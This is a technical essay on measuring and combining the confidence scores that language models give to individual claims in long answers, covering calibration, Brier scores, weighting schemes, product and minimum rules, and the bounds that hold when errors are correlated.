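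Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of cancellation in classifiers. A calibrated cancer test might assign a risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, some of whom belong to a subgroup where everyone has cancer and others to a subgroup where 20% do. They call the resulting loss the grouping loss. It is one of three parts of the expected Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

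The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among items with the same score, and the irreducible loss is what would remain if every score equalled the true probability. For the pooled claims about familiar and obscure people, the calibration loss, which is the only part a calibration test measures, is 0. The grouping loss is 0.03 and the irreducible loss is 0.17, so the Brier score is 0.20.

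The split by familiarity is plausible. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found a substantial grouping loss in language models, with confidence behaving differently depending on the subject's popularity.

The response scores in this example are in the right order, so mapping 0.75 to 0.90 and 0.65 to 0.50 would calibrate them without changing the claim scores.

### Calibrated responses, miscalibrated claims

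In the reverse case, suppose every response makes two claims. One has a confidence of 0.9 and is true 60% of the time. The other has a confidence of 0.5 and is true 80% of the time. The response score is always (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and the expected true share is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. The response scores are perfectly calibrated, but every claim's confidence is off by 0.3.

The claim scores are also in the wrong order, with a pooled AUROC of about 0.38, which is worse than chance. A cautious reader who deletes the claim scored 0.5 and keeps the one scored 0.9 lowers the expected true share from 0.7 to 0.6. Detecting this problem requires labels on individual claims, because it cannot be detected from the true share of each response, however many responses are labelled.

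Response scores can be calibrated while claim scores are not, even when the response score varies. For example, we can add responses in which half the claims have a confidence of 0.7 and are true 40% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.3 and are true 60% of the time. These responses have a score of 0.5, which matches their expected share of true claims, but the claim confidences are again off by 0.3.

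### A condition under which calibration carries over

The problem with the familiar and obscure biographies was that each claim's confidence did not reflect information in the confidences of the other claims. A claim at 0.8 is true 90% of the time if the other three claims in its biography are at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, but only 50% of the time if all three are at 0.6. Anyone who sees all four numbers can tell whether the biography is familiar or obscure.

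This suggests a condition. Require each claim's confidence to be right given all the confidences in its response:

$$P(z_i = 1 \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) = c_i \quad \text{for every claim } i$$

If this holds, the response score is calibrated. To prove it, start with the responses that share one particular list of confidences. Their expected true share is the average of their claims' probabilities of being true, and by the condition those probabilities are the confidences themselves:

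$$E[T \mid c_1, \dots, c_n] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(z_i = 1 \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = R$$

Now take all the responses with score $r$. They may have many different lists of confidences, but for each list the expected true share is $r$, so the average over the lists is $r$ too:

$$E[T \mid R = r] = E\bigl[\,E[T \mid c_1, \dots, c_n] \;\big|\; R = r\,\bigr] = r$$

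Applying the same averaging to all claims with confidence $p$ shows that the claims are also calibrated. The proof doesn't need the claims to be independent, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. Since the proof relies on this property of sums, it applies to the share of claims that are true but not to the probability that all of them are true.

The result also holds approximately. If each confidence is within 0.05 of the right value given the whole list, the response score is within 0.05 of the expected share of true claims, because the average error can't be larger than the largest error.

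The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The responses with claims at 0.9 and 0.5 violate it, but their scores are still calibrated because the two errors happen to cancel.

Statisticians call the second step of the proof the tower property. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) uses it to show that a forecast calibrated with respect to a detailed summary of itself is also calibrated with respect to any coarser summary. The implication holds only in that direction. Calibration given a list of confidences carries over to their mean because the list determines the mean. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary claim-level calibration, since a single claim's confidence doesn't determine the mean of its response.

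Summaries of calibrated probabilities can also be miscalibrated in classifiers that choose among several classes. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) distinguishes classwise calibration, which checks the probability of each class separately, from multiclass calibration, which checks the probabilities given the entire list. The first resembles a test on pooled claims and the second resembles the carry-over condition, except that only one class can be correct, while any number of claims can be true. The survey gives an example of a classifier that is classwise calibrated but miscalibrated for its highest predicted probability.

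The condition is nearly impossible to test for a response of ordinary length. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that conditioning on a whole list of class probabilities takes many samples, and Resin and colleagues say the strongest form of calibration is very hard to check except for yes-or-no outcomes. If we sort confidences into ten bins, the confidences of 25 claims can form more than 52 million combinations, even if we ignore their order, so almost every response in a test set would have its own combination.

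### Calibration within groups of prompts

A more practical approach is to group the prompts and calibrate the claims within each group. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, motivate this with questions about the capitals of US states and questions about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A model could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations, yet perfectly calibrated over both together.

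All claims in a response share a prompt and so belong to the same group $g$. Calibration within groups means

$$P(z_i = 1 \mid c_i, g) = c_i$$

Suppose also that once we know a claim's own confidence and its group, the other confidences in the response tell us nothing more about whether it is true. Then

$$P(z_i = 1 \mid c_1, \dots, c_n, g) = P(z_i = 1 \mid c_i, g) = c_i$$

The carry-over condition follows from averaging over the groups that a given list of confidences might come from. The approximation is therefore as good as the extra assumption. If the groups capture whatever makes one response's claims easier or harder than another's, the response score will be nearly calibrated. If they don't, the original problem remains within each group, as when responses are grouped by the subject's profession but difficulty depends on the subject's fame.

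For the biographies, the right groups are familiar and obscure subjects. Recalibrating within each group moves every confidence to 0.9 or 0.5, which calibrates both the claims and the responses. It also removes the grouping loss, so the Brier score of the claims falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

In practice, researchers aren't given the right groups, so Detommaso and colleagues form them by clustering the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The groups may overlap, since a question can be about mathematics and also require only high-school knowledge. Their basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how common the combination is, and shifts the confidences there by the average error. It repeats this until no large error is left. Each shift lowers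 the squared error on the data used for fitting, but some combinations contain very few examples, so the corrections can fit noise. This limits how fine the groups can be, and so how closely the method can approach the condition.

Detommaso and colleagues calibrated one score for each answer to a question. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied the method to claims in biographies and found that scores calibrated overall could be miscalibrated within subgroups.

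### Averaging never raises the squared error

Calibration may not survive averaging, but squared error behaves much better. Write $d_i = c_i - z_i$ for the error on claim $i$. The error of the response score is the average of these errors, and because squaring is a convex function, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares:

$$(R - T)^2 = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\right)^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2$$

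The left side is the squared error of the response score, and the right side is the average squared error of the response's claims. The difference between them is the variance of the errors $d_i$ within the response. The inequality holds for every response, whether or not the claims are calibrated or independent.

The gap can be very large. Take a response with 25 independent claims, each with a confidence of 0.8 and an 80% chance of being true. The expected squared error of a claim is

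$$0.8\,(0.2)^2 + 0.2\,(0.8)^2 = 0.16$$

The response score of 0.8 equals the expected share of claims that are true, so its expected squared error is the variance of the share of true claims. For 25 independent claims, that variance is 0.16/25 = 0.0064.

The response's Brier score is thus 25 times better than the claims', although both come from the same confidences, because overconfidence about one claim offsets underconfidence about another. The model is no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. If the 25 claims were always all true or all false together, the errors would not offset each other and both scores would be 0.16.

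For this reason, comparing Brier scores across the two levels is a poor way to judge whether a model is better calibrated at one than at the other. When *Atomic Calibration* reports higher Brier scores for claims than for responses, much of that difference comes from arithmetic. It is fairer to compare 0.0064 with the squared error of a constant score. Giving every such response a score of 0.8 without looking at it would also produce 0.0064, so in this example the response score contains no information about which responses are better.

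### Why ECE obeys no such rule

ECE can move in either direction, as the two examples show. Each distinct score in this table has its own bin, and the response Brier scores are calculated on the assumption that the claims within a response are independent.

| Example | Claim ECE | Response ECE | Claim Brier | Response Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and obscure biographies | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
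| Responses with claims at 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The Brier score necessarily falls in both rows, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15 in one and falls from 0.30 to 0 in the other.

The difference arises because the Brier score squares each error before averaging, while ECE averages the errors in a bin before taking the absolute value. The Brier inequality therefore holds for each response, but in ECE, positive and negative errors can cancel if their items share a bin. Claims from familiar and obscure biographies share the bin at 0.8, so their errors can cancel at the claim level, but their responses have different scores and fall into different bins. In the other example, the claims at 0.9 and 0.5 are in separate bins, but their errors can cancel at the response level because each pair belongs to one response.

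Squaring the gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value wouldn't make calibration at the claim level guarantee it at the response level. Detommaso and colleagues split the squared error in the standard way into a squared calibration error and the variance that remains among items with the same score. For the familiar and obscure biographies, the split is 0 + 0.20 for claims and 0.0225 + 0.0425 for responses. The total falls from 0.20 to 0.065, as the inequality requires, even though the calibration error rises.

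Wide bins can also hide miscalibration at the response level. With bins of width 0.2, the response scores of 0.65 and 0.75 fall into the same bin, where the mean score and the mean true share are both 0.70. The response ECE drops from 0.15 to 0, even though the scores have not changed. This is more likely with response scores than with claim scores, because averages tend to lie closer together than the numbers being averaged.

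### Weighting by claim or by response

So far, all responses in each example have had the same length. When lengths differ, pooling gives a response with 30 claims three times the weight of one with 10. Equal weighting instead gives every response the same total weight, so each claim in a response with $n$ claims counts $1/n$. Pooling is equivalent to drawing a claim at random from the whole collection, while equal weighting is equivalent to drawing a response at random and then a claim from it.

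The choice matters if length is related to accuracy, and it seems to be. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer responses have a lower share of supported claims, mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows, rather than because early mistakes lead to later ones.

Suppose half the responses are short, with 10 claims each, 90% of them true, and half are long, with 30 claims each, 50% of them true. Three quarters of all claims come from long responses, so the pooled accuracy is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. If every response counts equally, average accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. The comparison below uses two methods that each give every claim the same confidence.

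| Confidence for every claim | ECE, pooled claims | ECE, equal weight per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each method is perfect under one weighting and off by 0.10 under the other, so the weighting alone decides which one wins.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem because their data come in clusters, such as patients in a clinic or teeth in a mouth. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains that weighting clusters equally and weighting their members equally generally estimate different quantities when cluster size is related to the outcome. Neither is wrong, and the *CRT-Estimands Framework*, guidance for trials that randomize whole groups of people, bases the choice on the question being asked. Individuals get equal weight if each person matters equally, and clusters get equal weight if the question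 is how the treatment affects clusters. By the same reasoning, someone who extracts claims from thousands of responses to fill a database should want pooled calibration, while someone who wants to know how far to trust the claims in a typical response should want each response weighted equally.

Published figures can mix the two weightings. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes precision for each response and then averages, so each response counts equally. If a paper did that and also reported a pooled ECE, the method with a confidence of 0.60 would appear beside an accuracy of 70% and a calibration error of zero. Both numbers would be correct but would look inconsistent. *Atomic Calibration* computes its claim-level results over all claims and its response-level results over responses, so comparing the two levels changes both the weighting and the unit.

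With mixed weights, even the squared-error inequality can fail. Suppose one response contains a single false claim at 0.9, and another contains 99 true claims at 0.9. The squared error is 0.81 for the false claim and 0.01 for each of the others, so the pooled Brier score of the claims is 0.018. The two response scores have squared errors of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The inequality still holds within each response, and it holds for the averages if both levels use the same weights. Claims that satisfy the carry-over condition, however, are calibrated under either weighting, because the condition is on the full list of confidences, including its length.

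AUROC has a similar problem because it compares pairs of one true and one false claim. A long response with 15 true and 15 false claims has 225 such pairs, while a short one with 9 true claims and 1 false claim has 9. If we pool only the pairs within each response, the long response counts 25 times as much as the short one. If we instead pool all claims, nearly all pairs combine claims from different responses, so AUROC mostly measures whether confidence separates easy subjects from hard ones. In the familiar and obscure biographies, the pooled AUROC is 0.62, but within any one biography a claim at 0.8 is no more likely to be true than a claim at 0.6.

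*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured the same effect on reasoning traces, which are a model's written-out attempts at a question. Here a question corresponds to a response, and each attempt corresponds to a claim. Certainty scores separated correct from incorrect attempts better across questions than within a question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure. For one measure, a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one with probability 0.801 when the two were attempts at different questions, and 0.583 when they were attempts at the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost identical to the 0.801 for different questions, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

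## Rules for combining claim confidences into one score

So far the response score has been the mean of the claim confidences. Other formulas can give very different numbers. For example, two responses might have ten claims each. In the even response, every claim has a confidence of 0.9. In the uneven response, nine claims have 0.95 and one has 0.45.

| Rule | Even response | Uneven response |
|---|---|---|
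| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Someone who copies claims into a database should use the mean, because it predicts the error rate among the copied claims, which is one in ten for both responses. Someone who must follow ten instructions, where one mistake ruins the result, should use the product and slightly prefer the response with even confidences.

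But a reader with time to check one claim should prefer the uneven response, even though its lowest claim confidence is half that of the even response. If the claims are independent, checking the 0.45 claim and correcting it if necessary raises the probability that every claim is right from 0.28 to 0.63. Checking one claim in the even response raises that probability only from 0.35 to 0.39. This reader needs to know which claim has the lowest confidence, as well as its value.

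### The mean

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The mean of the claim confidences estimates the expected share of claims that are true. The carry-over condition is enough to make this estimate calibrated, even if the claims are dependent, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values. Dependence changes how widely the share of true claims varies but doesn't change its average.

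Adding a claim moves the mean towards the new confidence, by less and less as the response grows:

$$R_{n+1} = R_n + \frac{c_{n+1} - R_n}{n+1}$$

One claim at 0.45 among claims at 0.95 lowers the mean confidence by 0.05 in a response of ten claims and by 0.005 in a response of a hundred. The mean is the correct estimate of the share of claims that are true, but a serious error can have little effect on it in a long response. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows the same problem with true/false labels instead of confidences. When a response got the key information wrong, its share of true claims started low and rose with length, as correct details followed the false ones.

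The mean is the usual rule. Bouchard and colleagues use it as their main rule, and Abbasli and colleagues offer a choice between the mean and the minimum. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) averages the "faithfulness" of each claim. The model answers short questions about each claim without seeing its original response, and a claim's faithfulness falls if the answers contradict it or earlier claims. The average measures how consistent the model's answers are with its claims. It would estimate the share of claims that are true only if self-contradiction were about as common as error.

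### The product and the minimum

$$R_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The product of the claim confidences estimates the probability that every claim is true. The estimate is accurate when the claims are independent and correctly scored, and the next section derives the limits that hold without independence. Each added claim with a confidence below 1 lowers the product. At 0.9 per claim, it is 0.35 for ten claims, 0.07 for 25 and about 0.00003 for a hundred. These values are right if the claims are independent, because a hundred such claims almost certainly include an error. But the product is a poor way to compare responses of different lengths, since a response with one claim at 0.5 scores higher than a biography with 25 claims at 0.9 each.

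$$R_{\min} = \min_i c_i$$

The minimum confidence equals the probability that every claim is true only if all the other claims are true whenever the lowest-confidence claim is true. Otherwise it overestimates that probability. Adding claims can lower the minimum but never raise it, and the minimum is never lower than the product of the same confidences.

Another weakness of using the minimum is that the lowest of many noisy scores is often low because of the noise. Suppose a response has 25 claims, and a model repeats each of them in 90% of its responses. With ten resampled responses, each claim has about a 7% chance of getting an agreement score of 0.7 or below. If the claims vary independently, the chance that at least one of the 25 scores that low is 84%. The minimum would then make a claim look weak when none is, while the mean would stay close to 0.9.

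The choice between the product and the minimum can also determine what a claim's confidence means. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. They had labels only for the final answers, so they combined the step confidences into one score, using the product or the minimum, and trained that score to match the outcome. Suppose the model solves 80% of its ten-step problems. Under the product rule, the steps must average about 0.98 for the combined score to be 0.8, since ten steps at 0.8 have a product of only 0.11. Under the minimum rule, the weakest step should have a confidence of 0.8. Readers therefore need to know which rule was used in training to interpret a step's confidence.

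### The geometric mean and rank weights

$$R_{\text{geo}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

The geometric mean removes most of the product's dependence on length. It is the single confidence that, if assigned to every claim, would give the same product. For example, ten claims at 0.88 have the same product as the uneven response.

The geometric mean of the claim confidences estimates neither the expected share of true claims nor the probability that every claim is true. It can't exceed the ordinary mean, and it equals the mean only when all the confidences are equal, so with correct confidences it tends to underestimate the expected share of true claims. It is usually far above the product of the confidences. It is mainly useful for ranking responses of different lengths while penalizing weak claims a little more than the ordinary mean does.

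As claims are added, the geometric mean stabilizes much as the arithmetic mean does, except when a confidence is close to 0. If none of the resampled responses supports a claim, its agreement score is 0, which makes the geometric mean 0 regardless of the other claims' scores. For example, nine claims at 1 and one at 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.9 but a geometric mean of 0.

A rank-weighted mean sorts the claims and gives more weight to those near the top. In a simple linear version, where $r_i$ is the rank of claim $i$,

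$$R_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i (n+1-r_i)\,c_i}{\sum_i (n+1-r_i)}$$

The score depends on how the claims are ranked. If the claim with the lowest confidence comes first, the uneven response scores 0.86. This score estimates the share of claims that are true, with doubtful claims weighted more heavily, which few readers would want for its own sake. If the claims are ranked by importance, the response scores 0.86 when the doubtful claim is the most important and 0.94 when it is the least important.

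*All Claims Are Equal* tried weighting claims linearly by importance but left these weights out of its main metrics, because they assume that each claim matters strictly more than the one ranked below it. That is usually false. For example, a person's birth and death dates may well matter equally. Linear weights also don't stop the top claim's influence from shrinking as responses get longer. Its weight is $2/(n+1)$, about twice its weight in the plain mean, so it falls from 18% with ten claims to 2% with a hundred.

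### Importance weights

Instead of ranks, each claim can have its own weight $w_i$:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This estimates the weighted true share from the example of the doctor's diagnosis. *MAD-Fact* (2025) computes the same ratio from labels, using weights from a hierarchy of importance that it builds from a reference answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights reference facts by their relevance and salience, and also measures how many of them the response includes, so leaving out an important fact lowers the score more than leaving out a minor one. Both methods suit evaluation, where a reference exists. A user with a new question usually has no reference, so the weights would have to come from elsewhere, such as a model's guess at what the user cares about.

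Like the plain mean, the weighted mean works whether or not the claims are independent, but the confidences must now also be calibrated among claims of the same weight. Suppose a response makes equal numbers of important and minor claims, all with a confidence of 0.8. The important claims are true 70% of the time and the minor ones 90%, perhaps because the important ones are harder. The plain mean is 0.8, which matches the expected true share. If important claims have a weight of 3 and minor claims a weight of 1, the weighted mean is still 0.8, but the expected weighted true share is (3 × 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.75, so the weighted score is overconfident.

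If each claim's weight is fixed, the diagnosis makes up a smaller share of the total as the model adds details. In the doctor's response, which had nine details, the diagnosis carried 55% of the total weight. With 99 details at the same weights, it would carry only 10%. Giving the diagnosis a fixed fraction of the total weight would prevent this.

### Topic clusters

In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) want to stop minor or irrelevant parts of a long answer from having too much influence on its score. They sample five responses and measure how well the other four support each sentence of the first. Where the comparison is mostly neutral, they either split the sentence into claims or skip it. They then group the remaining pieces by topic. In an answer about Einstein, the topics may be his physics, his early career and his family. A piece can belong partly to several topics, and the memberships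 $\gamma_{h,k}$ of piece $h$ in each topic $k$ add up to 1.

Let $U(h)$ be the uncertainty of a piece, which is 1 minus its support, and let $N$ be the number of pieces. Each topic has a mass $M_k$ and an average uncertainty $U_k$, and the response score weights the topics by mass:

$$M_k = \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}, \qquad U_k = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\,U(h), \qquad U = \sum_k \frac{M_k}{N}\,U_k$$

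The masses add up to $N$ because each piece's memberships add up to 1. But the formula multiplies by $M_k$ after dividing by it, so the topics drop out:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h)\sum_k \gamma_{h,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h)$$

The published rule is therefore equivalent to the plain mean of the claim confidences. A topic that makes up a tenth of the response gets a tenth of the weight under both.

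The experiments are hard to interpret because, by the formulas, scores for the same pieces should be identical with clustering, without it, and when each piece belongs to exactly one topic. For GPT-4.1 mini's biographies, however, the correlation between uncertainty and FActScore was −0.708 with clustering, −0.679 without it, and −0.531 with one topic per piece. (The correlation is negative because uncertainty should be high where factuality is low.) On LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, it was −0.370 with clustering and −0.204 without. Either the software departs from the printed equations or the versions differed in some other way. Deciding which sentences to split or skip seems to matter more for the biographies, where removing that step weakened the correlation to −0.512.

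Topic weights change the score only if they aren't proportional to the number of claims in each topic. With equal weights, the score estimates the average share of true claims per topic, and adding claims to one topic doesn't reduce another's weight. But the score depends on how claims are grouped. If the doubtful claim in the uneven response has a topic to itself and the other nine share one, the score is (0.95 + 0.45)/2 = 0.70. If the response is split into two topics of five claims, the score is 0.90.

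### A comparison against the true share

Bouchard and colleagues tested several of these rules on responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. They used two datasets, one with 500 requests for biographies and the other with 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, each model wrote one response to be evaluated and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the responses and checked the pieces against Wikipedia.

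They scored claims by how strongly the other responses support them, by their position in a graph that links claims to supporting responses, or by turning each claim into a question and comparing repeated answers. They scored sentences in similar ways and also compared whole responses. The table shows the correlation between response score and true share for the best method of each kind, as a range over the five models.

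| What is scored | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, then averaged | 0.60–0.74 | 0.37–0.61 |
| Sentences, then averaged | 0.49–0.57 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Whole responses | 0.55–0.67 | 0.24–0.62 |

Averaging claim scores worked best in most cases, but the scorer that best separated true from false claims did not always give the best response scores. For Llama's answers on science and geography, scoring claims by their direct support from other responses gave an AUROC of 0.67, but the average of those scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the share of claims that were true. The best question-based scorer had a lower AUROC, 0.58, but a higher correlation, 0.48. One possible reason is that averaging cancels noise that varies from claim to claim but keeps any error that all the claims in a response share.

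The mean was the best rule overall, though the geometric mean and a rank-weighted mean beat it in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scorer. Taking the minimum lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that isolated low-confidence claims are weak indicators of the whole response's factuality. They would consider the minimum for high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

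This result depends heavily on the target. Each response's label was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, so a mean of claim confidences has an obvious advantage in predicting it. A target that requires every claim to be true would have been almost impossible to test on these data, because with 25 claims per response, 70% of them true, and independent errors, only about one response in 7,500 would have no mistakes.

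Correlation also doesn't test calibration, since halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. PageRank, one of the graph scorers, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and responses in the graph, so each claim gets a tiny score. On GPT-4o mini's biographies, PageRank's claim-level ECE was very poor, at 0.63, but its averaged scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the share of true claims, higher than any sentence scorer achieved for that model.

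### When every condition must hold

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether an agent, a language model that carries out a task with tools, has succeeded. Multiplying confidences suits this target because one fault can make the whole task fail. For example, a software repair that fixes the bug but breaks something else has failed, however many of its other parts are right.

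Their method starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task. A language model splits this into smaller claims, each necessary for success and together sufficient for it. For a bug fix, the claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that there are no new defects. The model restates general claims in terms of the particular task and keeps splitting them until it can check each one directly, up to five levels deep. It then cites steps from the record of the agent's work that support a claim, undermine it or leave it unverified. A separate call gives each final claim a confidence, and the score is the product of these confidences. Unlike the claims in the earlier examples, which came from a response, these are conditions for success that the model generates.

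In one case, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The claims about the main task had confidences between 0.93 and 0.96, and their product was 0.71. Multiplying in the confidences for claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the score to 0.58, although the agent had succeeded. In another successful run, the graph recorded that the system had rejected an invalid entry but not that the agent had then corrected it. One claim got a confidence of 0.10, which lowered the score to 0.08. When the method multiplies confidences, one badly judged claim can give a good result a low score, though a user who looks at the graph can find the mistake.

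King and colleagues evaluated 2,094 runs by three agents on software repair (SWE-Bench Verified), business workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) and other long tasks (SkillsBench). The baseline below is a direct request for one overall confidence. Qwen-3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, did the scoring in both cases.

| Benchmark | ECE, direct | ECE, graph | AUROC, direct | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
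| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SkillsBench | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The graphs greatly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the scores separated successes from failures, and they made that separation worse on software repair. Their Brier scores were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24, close to the roughly 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25 that come from giving every run the agent's average success rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because finding the success rate requires labelled runs, and the method is meant for people who have none. Temperature scaling, which also needs labels, removes much of the graphs' calibration advantage over direct confidence. After scaling, the ECE on EnterpriseOps-Gym is 0.16 for direct confidence and 0.07 for the graphs.

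Most of the improvement came from scoring the claims separately and multiplying their confidences. On a separate development set, the full method had an expected calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.35 for a version that built the same graph but asked for one overall confidence. King and colleagues then kept the graphs and claim confidences fixed and changed only the rule for combining the confidences.

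| Rule | EnterpriseOps-Gym ECE | EnterpriseOps-Gym AUROC | SWE-Smith ECE | SWE-Smith AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean of all final claims | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lowest possible all-true probability | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Model fitted to labelled claims | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
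| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Among the rules that need no labelled data, the product has the lowest ECE on both sets. The mean is badly calibrated because it estimates the share of conditions that hold, not the probability that all of them do. Yet the mean has a higher AUROC than the product on both sets, so reporting only ranking, as Bouchard and colleagues did with correlations, would have favoured the mean here too.

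The product has a practical advantage in a graph like this because it doesn't depend on how the claims are grouped. Multiplying confidences within each branch and then across branches gives the same number as multiplying the confidences of all the final claims at once. A mean of branch means can differ from the overall mean, as in the example with two topics.

The product may be well calibrated for Qwen because opposing errors roughly cancel. It assumes that every condition is necessary, but when three models checked a sample of Qwen's graphs for EnterpriseOps-Gym, only 42% to 64% of the necessity checks held, depending on the judge. Unnecessary conditions make the product too low, as does positive dependence, where conditions tend to hold or fail together. Overconfidence about the individual claims makes it too high. Qwen's average score on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.39, the same as the success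 rate, but when GPT-5.6 Sol built and scored the graphs, the same rule gave an average of 0.15.

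## Errors that occur together

Multiplying the claim confidences gives the probability that every claim is true only if the claims are independent, and claims in one response rarely are. They usually concern the same subject, the model writes them one after another, and the same method scores them all. Each of these facts can make errors occur together, even when no claim logically implies or contradicts another.

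### Where the correlation comes from

Several claims in a response may be false because the model knows little about the subject. In the example of familiar and obscure biographies, each claim is true 90% of the time if the subject is familiar and 50% of the time if not. Even if the claims are otherwise independent, two claims from the same biography have a correlation of 0.19. A false claim is evidence that the subject is obscure, so the other claims are less likely to be true.

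Real subjects differ widely in fame. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, built a test of long answers about rivers, natural disasters and car models. In 2024, 81 of the nearly 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page received a third of the views of those pages. Earlier studies they cite found a strong correlation between a subject's popularity and language models' knowledge of it.

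*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a possible mechanism for errors that occur together. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, internal activity contains one signal for familiar names and another for unfamiliar ones. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" signal, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar people and things. Amplifying the "known" signal slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent an answer. A signal like this could affect every claim in a biography at once.

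Correlation from a shared cause doesn't make the product of the confidences inaccurate if the confidences already reflect the cause. Suppose every claim about a familiar person has a confidence of 0.9 and every claim about an obscure person has 0.5. For four claims, the products are 0.66 and 0.06, which match the probabilities that all four are true. With equal numbers of each kind of biography, a confidence of 0.7 for every claim is also calibrated at the claim level, but its product is 0.24, while 36% of the biographies are wholly true. So only the correlation that remains once the confidences are known distorts the product.

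Errors can also propagate. If a model wrongly writes that Falkmark taught at Lund, it may go on to name her colleagues there and the building where she lectured. Accounting for how famous she is wouldn't remove this correlation between errors, because the later claims depend on what the model happened to write earlier.

Finally, the confidence scores in a response can share an error, because they often come from the same judge or the same set of resampled responses. If the resampled responses describe Falkmark's namesake instead of her, all her scores will be too low. Suppose ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and a method scores each one at either 0.8 or 1.0, with equal probability. If its errors are independent, the mean score is typically off by only 0.03, and the product of the scores averages 0.35, the correct probability that all ten are true. If it gives all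 ten the same score, the mean is always off by 0.1, and the product is either 0.11 or 1, which averages 0.55 even though the claims themselves are independent.

Asking the same judge repeatedly removes little of its error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each answer ten times, and ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and adding more ratings could not have raised that above about two.

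### The limits on the all-true probability

If we know the probability of each claim but nothing about how the claims depend on one another, we can still put limits on the all-true probability. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim. For the lower limit, consider the chance that at least one claim is false. That chance is greatest when no two claims are ever false together, and then it equals the sum of the separate chances of error, provided that the sum is at most 1. Therefore

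$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - c_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(T = 1) \;\le\; \min_i c_i$$

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. For ten claims that each have a 0.9 chance of being true, the chances of error add up to 1, so the bounds are 0 and 0.9. The two models in the earlier example reach these bounds. One gets exactly nine claims in ten right every time, and the other gives responses that are either entirely true or entirely false. If both models give every claim a confidence of 0.9, a claim-level calibration test can't distinguish them.

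| Claims | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
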